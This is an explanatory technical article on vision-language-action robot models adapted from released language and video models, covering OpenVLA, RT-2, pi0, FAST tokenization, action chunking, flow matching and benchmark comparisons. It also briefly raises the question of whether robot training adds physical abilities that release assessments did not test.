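# Vision-language-action robot models built on released open language models

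## What a vision-language-action model is and where it came from

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a program that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-processing component to an existing language model, then training the whole thing on recordings of robots doing tasks. The approach dates from 2023 and has grown quickly. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review 89 works from December 2022 to October 2026, including 38 VLAs that handle objects and 12 that steer a robot through a space.

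### One instruction, step by step

In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) tested their new vision-language-action model (VLA) of the same name by instructing a robot arm mounted on a table to put a carrot in a bowl.

The instruction goes to a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token enters the program as a list of numbers. The model transforms these numbers using its weights, also called parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. OpenVLA has about seven billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. A model is called released, or open-weight, when its developer publishes the weights, and the developer cannot recall it afterward. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers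 at most remote access, the model is closed.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model extended to accept images as well as text, so a user can supply a photograph and ask which object is the carrot. It answers in text. To move the carrot, the robot needs a policy, which is any program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In the carrot test, the policy ran in a loop about five times a second. Each time, it took the current camera image and the instruction and output one small movement, made up of a shift and turn of the gripper and a command to open or close it. OpenVLA is a VLM that its developers trained to serve as a policy.

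The training data for that consists of demonstrations, which are recordings of the images and movements as a robot is guided through a task, usually by a person at the controls. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of the carrot task, varying the positions of the carrot and the bowl but always starting with the carrot to the left of the bowl. They then fine-tuned the model on these recordings, meaning they trained the existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The demonstrations came from the same type of arm used in the test. This matters because every robot body, or embodiment, has its own joints, gripper and cameras, so a command that lowers one arm's gripper onto a carrot may drive another's into the table.

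The fine-tuned model put the carrot in the bowl in 7 of 10 attempts (rollouts). When the team replaced the carrot with an eggplant, which appeared in none of the 50 demonstrations, the model succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts. Five attempts are too few to establish a success rate. Eggplants were also not entirely new to the model, because its earlier training data included recordings of a different robot putting an eggplant into a pot.

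### Why robotics borrowed language models

Learned robot policies have long had trouble with situations outside their training data. A policy that has learned one skill may cope with a new object position or different lighting, but it often fails when faced with clutter, an unfamiliar object or a new instruction. More data would help, but robot data is slow to collect. The demonstrations behind RT-2, Google DeepMind's first VLA, came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023).

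Kim and colleagues report that the largest robot datasets of 2024 held between 100,000 and 1 million examples. They estimate that the language model and image encoders used in OpenVLA were trained on something like trillions of tokens of text and images from the internet. One robot example is a whole recording with many images and movements, so converting to the same units narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Robot datasets have grown since then. Kadam and Parsa report that LingBot-VLA, a model from January 2026, was trained on about 20,000 hours of robot data, which is still little compared with the data on the web.

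Models trained on internet data already had much of what robot policies lacked. They could recognise a huge range of objects and understand instructions that nobody had scripted for them. Starting from such a model looked attractive because it already associated the word "carrot" with pictures of carrots, so the scarce robot data could be used to teach movement. The pretrained model that such a system is built on is called its backbone.

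Roboticists had first used language models as planners. The model split a request into steps and chose each step from a list of skills, such as grasping or placing, which separate controllers carried out. Brohan and colleagues objected that these controllers did not benefit from the planner's training on web data. They instead trained the VLM itself to output the movements.

Brohan and colleagues tested how much pretrained weights help by training a five-billion-parameter version of their model from scratch. It performed so poorly that they did not repeat the experiment at 55 billion parameters.

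The OpenVLA experiments had more mixed results. On the carrot task, the pretrained OpenVLA model did worse than Diffusion Policy, which Kim and colleagues trained from scratch on the same 50 demonstrations and which succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. OpenVLA did better when the table held several objects and the instruction named one to move onto a plate, scoring 75% to Diffusion Policy's 25%.

Kim and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA without its robot pretraining. The full model trained on 970,000 robot recordings pooled from many laboratories before being fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations of each task, while this version was fine-tuned directly from the VLM. Averaged over six tabletop tasks, it scored 43.4%, no better than the 48.5% of Diffusion Policy, which was trained from scratch. The full OpenVLA scored 67.2%. The gain came from combining the VLM with a large amount of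 robot data, and much of it appeared where the robot had to work out which object the instruction meant.

A later ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time) suggests the same. It tested π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence presented in April 2025. According to Kadam and Parsa's summary, continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data mainly helped with objects that the robot data lacked, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and other places mattered more when the robot worked in a home it had never been in.

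### RT-2 and OpenVLA

The term "vision-language-action model" comes from the paper on RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023. Brohan and colleagues treated robot movement as text by writing each movement as a short string of whole numbers. They gave a vision-language model a camera image and a question asking what the robot should do, and trained it to answer with the numbers. They also kept training it on the web images and text it had originally learned from, because a model trained only on robot data at this stage generalised less well.

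In about 6,000 trials on real robots, RT-2 did about as well on tasks from the training data as RT-1, a far smaller predecessor trained on the same robot data. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it did about twice as well. RT-2 also did some things that were not in the robot recordings. It could move an apple to a particular number on request, and a variant that wrote out a short plan before moving identified a rock as something it could use as a hammer.

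Web data helped RT-2 use its physical skills in more situations and on more objects, but the skills themselves were limited to those in the robot recordings, such as picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers. Brohan and colleagues attributed this limit to the narrow range of skills in their dataset. In this early example, recognition and language carried over to the robot, but dexterity had to come from another source.

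Google DeepMind published RT-2's method but not its weights. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers that sent the robot one to three movements a second. Brohan and colleagues noted as a limitation that few VLMs were generally available to build on, and they hoped for more open ones. Published weights are the convenient way to build a VLA, but they wrote that access to fine-tune a proprietary model would also be enough, so a company could in principle sell that access without releasing its weights.

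OpenVLA was the open counterpart. Kim and colleagues, from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions, released it in June 2024. Its backbone contains Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released the year before. Open VLMs had already been used for robot control. RoboFlamingo, from November 2023, added a lightweight control module to one and was tested on a simulated benchmark. Kim and colleagues describe OpenVLA as the first open generalist VLA, meaning it covers many tasks and more than one robot. They published the weights, code and training data.

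The OpenVLA team also compared their model with RT-2-X, a closed version of RT-2 trained on data from many laboratories. Both models used a flawed dataset in which every demonstration began with a recorded movement of zero, and models trained on those recordings tended to freeze. The team deleted the empty steps before training OpenVLA. They could only send queries to RT-2-X, not retrain it, so they always used its second most likely movement instead of its first.

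With that patch in place, OpenVLA beat RT-2-X by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks, with about an eighth of the parameters. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the margin to the cleaner data, so it doesn't only reflect the difference between the two designs. In the tests on one of the two robots, RT-2-X, which is much larger and had kept training on web data, did better on tasks that depended on unfamiliar objects or concepts from the internet.

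As of December 2026, newer models have superseded both. Most of the recent VLAs that handle objects output a short sequence of movements at a time, where OpenVLA output one, and many are smaller than OpenVLA. By August 2026, *XPolicyLab* (2026), a shared toolkit for running and comparing robot policies, covered 42 open policies, including some older kinds that are not VLAs.

Not all of the newer open systems descend from language models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts open robot policies into VLAs and world-action models. A world-action model usually starts from a model that generates video, and it learns to predict what the camera will show next together with the robot's movements. A language model can also control a robot without being trained to output movements, by writing control code or calling other programs that move the robot. *A Survey of Robot-Learning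 Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) draws its main dividing line between systems whose skill is stored in fixed weights, including RT-2 and OpenVLA, and agents that write and revise their own code.

Meta published Llama 2 as a text model. About a year later, people at other institutions had turned it into a program that moves robot arms, with no outside help beyond the published files and a large computing budget. This is a retrofit, an ability that someone, often not the developer, adds to a model after its release. Developers commonly run safety tests on a model when they publish it and report the results, and this release assessment covers the model as it stands on that day. This raises two questions. How capable are these robot models, as of December 2026, on tasks and in places that their training did not cover? And does robot training give a published text model physical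 abilities that its release assessment never tested?

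## Joining cameras and robot data to a released language model

Two rounds of training separate Llama 2 from OpenVLA. The first connected the language model to images and the second to robot movements.

### One image through OpenVLA

Llama 2 represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, so an image must be converted into lists of that length before the model can process it. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) gives the exact dimensions at each stage.

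The program first resizes the camera image to 224 by 224 pixels. Two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, each divide it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An encoder is a network that turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its content, with 1,024 numbers per patch for DINOv2 and 1,152 for SigLIP. DINOv2 learned from images alone and its output better captures fine spatial detail, while SigLIP learned from images paired with text and its output contains more information about what an object is.

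OpenVLA joins the two lists for each patch end to end, giving 2,176 numbers. The number of patches stays at 256, so the second encoder doesn't lengthen the input to the language model. A projector, a small two-layer network, then converts each joined list into a list of 4,096 numbers, which Llama 2 processes the same way it processes a word.

The 256 image tokens come right after the start-of-text token, followed by the instruction. Llama 2 processes the whole sequence and outputs seven tokens, which together encode one movement of the arm. It receives no earlier images and no information about the arm's joint positions. An instruction such as "put carrot in bowl" takes up only a few tokens, so image tokens make up most of the input at every step.

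The OpenVLA team started from Prismatic-7B, a VLM that had already been through the first round of training. Its developers had attached the two encoders and the projector to Llama 2 and fine-tuned the result on about a million examples, some with images and some with text only. The weights of DINOv2, SigLIP and Llama 2 were all public, but their training data was not.

Others have repeated this step with different language models. *VLA-OS* (2025) describes adding the same two encoders to Qwen2.5, a family of text-only models from Alibaba, using the same mixture of examples. Its code works with any language model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. Releasing a model without vision therefore does little to stop others from adding it. Some newer designs drop the separate encoder. NEO-VLA, the model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), passes pixels through a lightweight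 layer into a backbone that handles both images and text.

### Training on 970,000 demonstrations

The robot data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings that many laboratories converted to a common format. It held more than 70 datasets and over 2 million recordings when the OpenVLA team used it. According to *OpenVLA*, the team kept only object-handling datasets with at least one camera watching the scene from outside and a single arm controlled through the position of its gripper. This gave every recording the same kind of input and output.

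The team then set how often the model would see each dataset, mostly using the sampling weights from Octo, an earlier open robot policy. Octo's developers had raised the share of datasets with varied tasks and scenes and had cut or removed repetitive ones. BridgeData V2 (recorded on a WidowX arm), Google's Fractal and a set from Kuka arms together supplied almost 39% of the mixture, while several other datasets supplied less than half a percent each.

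DROID, a large and varied dataset recorded on Franka arms, started with a 10% share of the training data. The model's accuracy in predicting the movements in DROID stayed low, so the team removed DROID for the last third of training and divided its share among the other datasets. They suggested that learning from such diverse data might require a larger model or a larger share for DROID.

OpenVLA learned to predict the next token, like other language models, except that only errors on action tokens counted. Language models usually pass through their training data once or twice. OpenVLA passed through its data 27 times, because its success rate on the real robot kept rising until it predicted more than 95% of the training action tokens correctly. The run took 14 days on 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. (OpenVLA's web page gives 15 days.) Training changed all seven billion weights,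 including those of Llama 2, and used no web data.

To measure what the pooled data contributed, the team trained a second version on BridgeData V2 alone. Across 80 attempts at eight tasks, the full model succeeded 76.3% of the time and the BridgeData-only version 45.6%. It did no worse than the full model on the task that tested whether the robot chose the named object, but it did worse with unfamiliar objects, positions and scenes.

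Later experiments make the pool look less useful. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer open VLM, on 232,600 Open X-Embodiment recordings before training it on the test tasks. This added step lowered success from 53.8% to 27.8% on simulated humanoid tasks, and from 50.3% to 30.2% on simulated two-arm tasks with little task data. On the two-arm tasks, extra recordings from the same simulator instead raised success to 79.7%. In *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a small model. It opened a simulated laptop in 20% of attempts after large-scale pretraining on many robots, and in 38% after training on varied tasks from the same simulator.

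The choice of test robot probably explains much of this disagreement. OpenVLA's ablation was run on a WidowX arm, the type used to collect the largest single dataset in its training mixture. The later tests used two-armed and humanoid robots, which differ much more from the single arms in OpenVLA's training data.

### Design experiments

Before the full training run, the OpenVLA team tested its main design choices on BridgeData V2 alone to save time and compute. It first compared backbones. Policies built on IDEFICS-1 and LLaVA, two earlier open VLMs, did about equally well with one object on the table. With several objects and an instruction naming one, LLaVA's success rate was 35 percentage points higher, averaged over five tasks. Prismatic's success rate was roughly 10 points higher than LLaVA's on both kinds of task.

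The team credited Prismatic's advantage to its pair of encoders, but their ablation only weakly supports this. Removing DINOv2 lowered success from 45.6% to 40.6%, and each figure has a standard error of more than five points.

Raising the image resolution to 384 by 384 pixels tripled training time but did not change the success rate, even though higher resolution improves VLMs on many tests of image understanding.

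Training the vision encoder greatly improved the policies' success rate. VLM developers often freeze the encoder, leaving its weights fixed, to preserve what it learned from the web. The team tried both frozen and trainable encoders with two VLMs. Where it tested both, policies with a trainable encoder succeeded in 80.0% of attempts and those with a frozen one in 46.7%. The team abandoned some of the frozen tests because the robot moved erratically and almost never succeeded. The team suspected that encoders trained on web images miss the fine spatial detail needed for precise control.

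### Does a better vision-language model make a better robot model?

Starting from a pretrained vision-language model (VLM) helps a great deal, but among models of the size that most robot builders use, scores on general tests do little to predict which VLM will control a robot best. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) says builders moved to smaller backbones, such as the roughly three-billion-parameter PaliGemma in Physical Intelligence's π0, because the models need to run in real time on the robot's own hardware.

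The most direct test is *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which turned nine open VLMs into robot policies by the same method, adding less than 1% new parameters to each, and tested them in three simulators. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up six of the nine. The table shows selected results. Calvin scores are the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, and the other two columns are success rates.

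| Backbone | Parameters in the policy | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

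On Calvin, the VLMs that were better at answering questions about images also made better policies. There was no such link on the other two simulators, and Kosmos-2, the smallest and one of the oldest models, did best on SimplerEnv. Each SimplerEnv figure comes from 96 attempts, so gaps of a few points mean little. Each LIBERO-10 figure comes from 500 attempts, so the ten-point lead of the 2B Qwen3 model over the 8B one is harder to attribute to chance. When Zhang and colleagues trained some of the same architectures from random weights, performance collapsed.

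Some VLMs also received extra training on skills that seemed relevant to robots, such as pointing to a location or judging distances. One model improved by about 20% at pointing, but none of these VLMs made a better policy than the original.

Vision was the weak spot. Freezing PaliGemma's vision encoder cut its Calvin score from 3.5 tasks to 0.5, while freezing its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues also taught Qwen3-VL-4B to predict movements from real robot images, then froze its vision encoder and trained it as a policy. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% if the first stage had updated the encoder, but stayed at 28.0% if it had updated only the language part. Because the first-stage images were real photographs, the artificial look of simulated scenes does not fully explain the encoder's difficulty. According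 to *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), another study, VLASER, also found a visual gap between adapting a VLM and learning to act.

Other comparisons also show that increasing model size alone helps little in this range. Ye and colleagues found that a 4B version of Qwen3-VL beat the 2B version by 18.1 points on one benchmark, but that moving to 8B added less than a point. On Calvin, the 0.5B and 7B versions of Song and colleagues' model completed an average of 3.65 and 3.75 tasks in a row. How they fed in the camera views made a much bigger difference. The model completed 3.68 tasks when the outside and gripper views were stacked into a single image, and 1.50 when each view went in as a separate sequence of tokens.

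Zhang and colleagues used no physical robots, but *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) did, and it also found no steady gain from larger backbones. Google's Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only a policy built on the older PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt.

The best evidence that scale can help is from November 2026. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, attached the same kind of action network to backbones from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, the largest being DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They kept every backbone frozen and trained only the action network. Their main findings were:

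- **Few demonstrations.** With five demonstrations per task on one set of LIBERO tasks, the largest backbone reached 77.4%, a 32B one 61.2% and a 2B one 39.4%. With 50 demonstrations, the largest and the 32B model were level at about 95%.
- **Changed scenes.** On LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects and surroundings, the largest backbone scored 45.1%. The five smaller ones scored between 22.8% and 31.3%, in no consistent order of size.
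- **A real robot.** A two-armed robot plugged in a phone charger in 9 of 10 attempts with the largest backbone and in 4 of 10 with a 2B one.

These gains probably overstate the effect of size. Freezing the backbone hurt smaller models in the earlier experiments, so a small model whose backbone was also trained might close some of the gap. DeepSeek's model was the only backbone of its size, and it received more than twice as many input tokens per observation in the one benchmark where Yu and colleagues give the count. On the charger task, they also tested the far smaller backbone of π0.5, which had already been trained on a large amount of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. When they moved the charger or the socket, it succeeded in 7 of 15, compared with 8 of 15 for the largest backbone, but these are too few trials to tell which is better.

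Training the backbone for robot work may therefore give much of the benefit of a larger backbone. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compared backbones that differed only in their weights, using the same action network, task data and training budget. Continued pretraining for robot work, with open data and 16 GPUs, raised results by 7.6 to 21.4 points.

Ordinary robot training may also leave some of a VLM's ability unused. In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), researchers at Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and elsewhere trained nine backbones with the same recipe and found that a VLM's general ability correlated only weakly with its success as a policy. The correlation strengthened when they also trained the models to write out their reasoning, including which way the gripper should move. Descriptions of the goal alone did not help.

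Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested how much a policy uses its instruction. They trained a one-billion-parameter policy on short movements such as "move upward", then changed the image while keeping the instruction fixed. With the matching image, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases. With a blank image, this fell to 63%, where chance is 50%. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it fell to 35%, so the policy followed the image more often than the instruction. A blank image is unlike anything in the policy's training, which may account for part of the drop to 63%, but it doesn't explain why the policy usually moved the wrong way when given the opposite movement's image.

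Their remedy was to pretrain without images. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short segments, labelled each with a simple description of the movement, and trained the policy to predict the movement from the description and the arm's current state. This worked better than the same kind of pretraining with images, and mixing the two worked best. On real robots, the mixture succeeded 83.3% of the time, 45 percentage points more than a policy with no robot pretraining. In simulation, it beat that baseline by 17.8 points on one benchmark and by 3.4 on LIBERO, where the baseline already succeeded more than 90% of the time.

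## Turning the model's output into robot motion

A language model outputs tokens, but a robot arm needs distances and angles. OpenVLA converts the tokens with a method its developers took from RT-2. The method works for slow, simple movements but fails for fast ones, so many newer robot models replace some or all of it.

### Movements as tokens

OpenVLA represents each movement as seven numbers. Three specify how to shift the gripper, three how to turn it, and one whether to open or close it. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the same format for a simulated construction robot in *Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks*. In their system, a conventional control program, rather than the learned model, calculates the torque each joint needs to produce the shift and turn.

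*OpenVLA* takes the range of each number in the robot actions in its training data, leaves out the lowest and highest 1% of values, and divides the rest into 256 equal bins. If the range for up-and-down shifts is −5 to +5 cm, each bin is 10/256 cm, or 0.39 mm, wide. An upward move of 1.2 cm lies 6.2 cm above the bottom of the range, which puts it in bin 158, counting from zero. To turn bin 158 back into a movement, the program uses the middle of the bin, about 1.19 cm. The error is about 0.1 mm, and for any move inside the range it cannot exceed half a bin.

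Ignoring the extremes keeps the bins narrow. RT-2 had used the full range, from the smallest value to the largest, so a single faulty recording with a 50 cm jump in each direction would stretch the range tenfold and make every bin 3.9 mm wide.

Each bin also needs a token. Llama 2's vocabulary has only 100 spare entries for new tokens, so the team replaced the 256 least-used entries, which are the last 256 in the list, with action tokens. The language model's structure stayed the same, and the standard method for training it to predict text also trained it to predict movements. Much of the method's appeal is that people can therefore reuse existing software for training language models.

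The standard method rewards the model only for the probability it gives to the correct token. If the answer is bin 158, the method penalizes a guess of bin 159 as much as a guess of bin 3, even though bin 159 would put the gripper less than half a millimetre off.

### Where plain binning fails

OpenVLA produces the seven tokens for each movement one at a time, and each token requires a pass through the language model. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, it produces about six movements, or 42 tokens, a second. Robots that fold clothes often make 50 movements a second, which would require 350 tokens a second for one arm and 700 for two. At 42 tokens a second, OpenVLA would need about 17 seconds to compute one second of two-armed motion.

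The other problem arises in training, so a faster computer would not fix it. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, point out that an arm hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second, so most tokens nearly repeat the ones before. A model can score well by copying the last movement, and then it learns little else. To demonstrate this, they trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four random points, with the curve divided into anywhere from 25 to 800 steps. More steps did not make the curve harder to draw, but the error rose steeply until the model just repeated its first value.

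This may be why OpenVLA failed to learn DROID well. Pertsch and colleagues attribute the failure to the binning, because DROID contains 15 movements a second and the datasets that OpenVLA learned well had fewer.

### Action chunks

Most newer VLAs output short sequences of movements called action chunks. The robot carries out several movements before it needs the model again, which gives a slow model more time to compute the next chunk. Chunks also make the motion more consistent and reduce the build-up of small errors, in which each slightly wrong movement takes the robot a little further from the situations in the demonstrations.

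While the robot carries out a chunk of predicted movements, it does not react to new images. If someone moves the bowl, the arm continues toward the old position until the next prediction. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, predicted 50 movements at a time. Their robots that make 50 movements a second carried out only 25 of these, or half a second's worth, before the model predicted a new chunk. In their tests, averaging overlapping chunks made the policy worse.

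Chunking alone doesn't help a model that produces one token at a time. A single OpenVLA movement takes seven passes through the model, so a chunk of eight takes 56. Developers therefore either encode the chunk in fewer tokens or have the model generate the whole chunk at once.

### FAST: compressing the chunk

Pertsch and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, took the first approach. Their method, FAST, uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. The transform rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, and gives the strength of each.

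For example, four consecutive movements along one axis, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, might be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The transform gives the strengths 1.00, −0.45, 0.00 and −0.03. FAST multiplies these by 10 and rounds them to 10, −4, 0 and 0. Because the movement is smooth, the first two numbers hold nearly all the information. Reversing the steps gives 0.24, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.76, which is close to the original. A larger multiplier would preserve more detail but compress less.

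FAST does this for each of the robot's dimensions and then lists all the slow waves first, so the model predicts the overall shape of the motion before the details. Pertsch and colleagues found that this order made the robot's behaviour more stable. Byte-pair encoding, which language models use on text, then merges common combinations, including long runs of zeros, into single tokens. The table shows how many tokens one second of motion takes under each method.

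| Data | Movements per second | Numbers per movement | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 5 | 7 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 15 | 7 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 20 | 7 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a T-shirt (two arms) | 50 | 14 | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm in most of these cases, regardless of control frequency, which suggests that the count reflects the complexity of the motion. Policies trained with FAST learned to clear a table and fold a T-shirt, tasks on which policies trained with binning made no progress. Replacing binning with FAST in OpenVLA also greatly improved its T-shirt folding, so the backbone was not the main obstacle. A policy trained on DROID with FAST could do simple tasks, such as opening cupboards, at three universities in rooms that were not in its training data.

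FAST still produces its tokens one at a time, and one second of motion took about 750 milliseconds to compute on an RTX 4090. That was tolerable for the stationary arms in these tests, but it leaves little time to react to anything that moves.

Several later methods learn the compression from data. *FASTer* (2025) combines a learned tokenizer with a model that runs faster by outputting tokens in blocks. The tokenizer in *ActionPiece* (2026) learns to match the order of its tokens to the physical order of the movements, so that neighbouring tokens stand for similar motions. Plain binning has this property within each dimension, but compression can lose it.

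### OpenVLA-OFT: the whole chunk in one pass

Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from OpenVLA's pretrained weights and fine-tuned the model to produce the whole chunk of actions at once. They called the result OpenVLA-OFT.

A language model normally computes each token from the ones before it. Kim and colleagues removed that restriction and gave the model an empty placeholder for each number in the chunk, so that it fills them all in a single pass. Generating the numbers one at a time would take 56 passes for a chunk of eight movements.

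They also stopped using tokens for the output, replacing the final layer of Llama 2, which scores every word in the vocabulary, with a small network that outputs the seven numbers directly. They trained it on the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements, known as L1 loss, so small errors are now penalized less than large ones.

The team added the changes one at a time and tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives speeds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and success rates on the ten longest tasks. The diffusion rows show an alternative output method that starts from random numbers and refines them over many passes.

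| Version | Movements per second | Delay per query | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OpenVLA | 4.2 | 240 ms | 53.7% |
| Whole movement in one pass | 15.9 | 63 ms | not tested |
| Chunks of eight, still using bins | 108.8 | 74 ms | 86.5% |
| Chunks of eight, direct numbers (OpenVLA-OFT) | 109.7 | 73 ms | 90.7% |
| Chunks of eight, diffusion with 50 passes | 4.2 | 1,907 ms | 91.1% |
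| Chunks of eight, diffusion with 10 passes | 19.3 | 415 ms | 91.0% |

Predicting a chunk of actions in one pass raised average success across the four LIBERO task sets from 76.5% to 90.2%, and outputting numbers directly instead of bins raised it to 95.3%. The 50-pass diffusion version was no faster than the original OpenVLA but did far better, so speed does not explain the gain. Adding a wrist camera and the robot's joint positions as inputs raised success further, to 97.1%. All these figures are for the best saved version of each model, which tends to inflate them a little.

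The next tests used ALOHA, a real robot with two arms. OpenVLA had trained only on single arms, with one camera and far slower control. The new version produced 77.9 movements a second on this robot, compared with 1.8 for the original, even when the original had a lighter set of inputs. It also had the highest average score on four tasks, ahead of π0 and another model, both of which had trained on large amounts of two-armed data. Each task used between 20 and 300 demonstrations. A pretrained robot model can therefore be adapted to a quite different body and a different form of output at the same time. Removing OpenVLA's robot pretraining still lowered the score on LIBERO by 5.2 points.

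In the ALOHA tests, the model also followed instructions poorly until Kim and colleagues added a component that feeds the instruction into the vision encoders. Without it, the robot approached the named object only 33% of the time, the same rate as choosing at random among three. The team could not say why this happened on ALOHA but not in LIBERO.

Predicting a single set of numbers can also fail when demonstrations differ. If half pass to the left of a cup and half to the right, a model trained with L1 loss tends toward the median and may steer between the two paths, possibly into the cup. The team's demonstrations used consistent strategies, so their tests did little to check for this problem.

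### π0: a separate network for movement

Flow matching, the variant of diffusion that Physical Intelligence used for π0, can represent several different good actions for the same situation. Black and colleagues kept the PaliGemma backbone for images and text and added an action expert, a smaller network of 300 million parameters that they trained from scratch to handle only the robot's joint positions and movements. The two networks have separate weights but exchange information inside each layer, so the action expert can use everything PaliGemma computes about the scene.

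In training, the team took a real chunk of movements from a demonstration, A, and a set of random numbers of the same size, N. They blended the two, using a fraction t between 0 and 1:

X = tA + (1 − t)N

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. As t grows, X moves in a straight line from N to A at a constant rate of A − N. The network v receives the blend X, the fraction t and the observation o, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions. It learns to predict that rate by minimising the average of

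‖v(X, t, o) − (A − N)‖²

over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of t. (Black and colleagues print the target as N − A, but their own rule for generating movements requires A − N.) They chose mostly low values of t, where the blend is nearly all noise, because they thought that working out the right general movement from the images was the hard part.

When the robot runs, A is unknown. The program starts with fresh noise at t = 0, and the network predicts a direction to move in. The program moves a tenth of the predicted amount, then repeats the process with a new prediction, for ten steps in all. If one number starts at −0.6 and should end at 0.4, the ideal rate is 1.0, so each step adds 0.1. In practice, the predicted direction changes along the way. Early on, it may point between two good options, such as left and right of the cup, and later steps settle on one of them. Different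 starting noise can lead to different choices. *ACG* (2025) describes this ability to capture varied human demonstrations as a central strength of flow matching and diffusion policies.

The ten passes are quick because only the small action expert repeats. On an RTX 4090, processing three camera images takes 14 milliseconds, one pass through the VLM takes 32, and the ten passes through the action expert take 27. The total is 73 milliseconds for a chunk of 50 movements, which is one second of motion on the faster robots.

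Black and colleagues also trained OpenVLA on π0's data and compared the two on five tasks, including folding shirts and bagging groceries. π0 did far better, even when trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. They attribute OpenVLA's poor results to its not predicting actions in chunks. A much smaller version of π0, with no pretrained VLM, also beat OpenVLA, so for these dexterous tasks the way a model produced movements seems to have mattered more than its backbone. However, each score averages only 10 attempts per task, and OpenVLA was not designed for such high-frequency data.

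Flow matching has some disadvantages. Pertsch and colleagues trained a version of π0 with FAST on the same mixture of robot data. It matched the performance of the original flow-matching version with a fifth of the GPU-hours, although it took about seven times as long to compute each chunk. It also followed instructions more closely in tests on DROID tasks, where the flow-matching version often ignored them.

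Developers are also trying to shorten the ten-step process. The method in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's most recent movements instead of random noise, since the next second of motion usually resembles the last.

Either way, the original language model needs little change. FAST keeps its structure the same, and Black and colleagues wrote that their framework would work with any pretrained vision-language model. The choice of output method therefore puts few limits on which released models people can turn into robot policies.

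### World-action models

OpenVLA and π0 start from models that were trained on text and still images. World-action models start instead from a video generator or another model pretrained to predict how a scene changes over time, as NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains.

World-action models take much the same inputs as VLAs. Praxis-1, an open-weight world-action model from the video company Runway, receives camera images, the robot's state and a task, and outputs movements, according to the company's *Praxis-1 is now available*. Unlike a VLA, a typical world-action model also predicts the video that those movements should produce.

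*OpenWAM*, a framework from Stanford, adapts Wan2.2-5B, a released video model, to control robots. The team trained the model on more than 10,000 hours of robot video. Ordinary video generators can process all the frames of a clip together, so early frames may depend on later ones. A robot has only the past to work from, so the team trained the model to predict strictly forward in time. They then added an action expert that shares information with the video model, much as π0's does with its VLM. The framework can generate video and movements together, or generate the video first and then movements that fit it. Because this gives physical abilities to a video generator, concerns about untested physical abilities extend beyond released language models.

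The robot company 1X controls its humanoid NEO with a model that generates a video from a text description of the task. The system then derives the robot's movements from that video.

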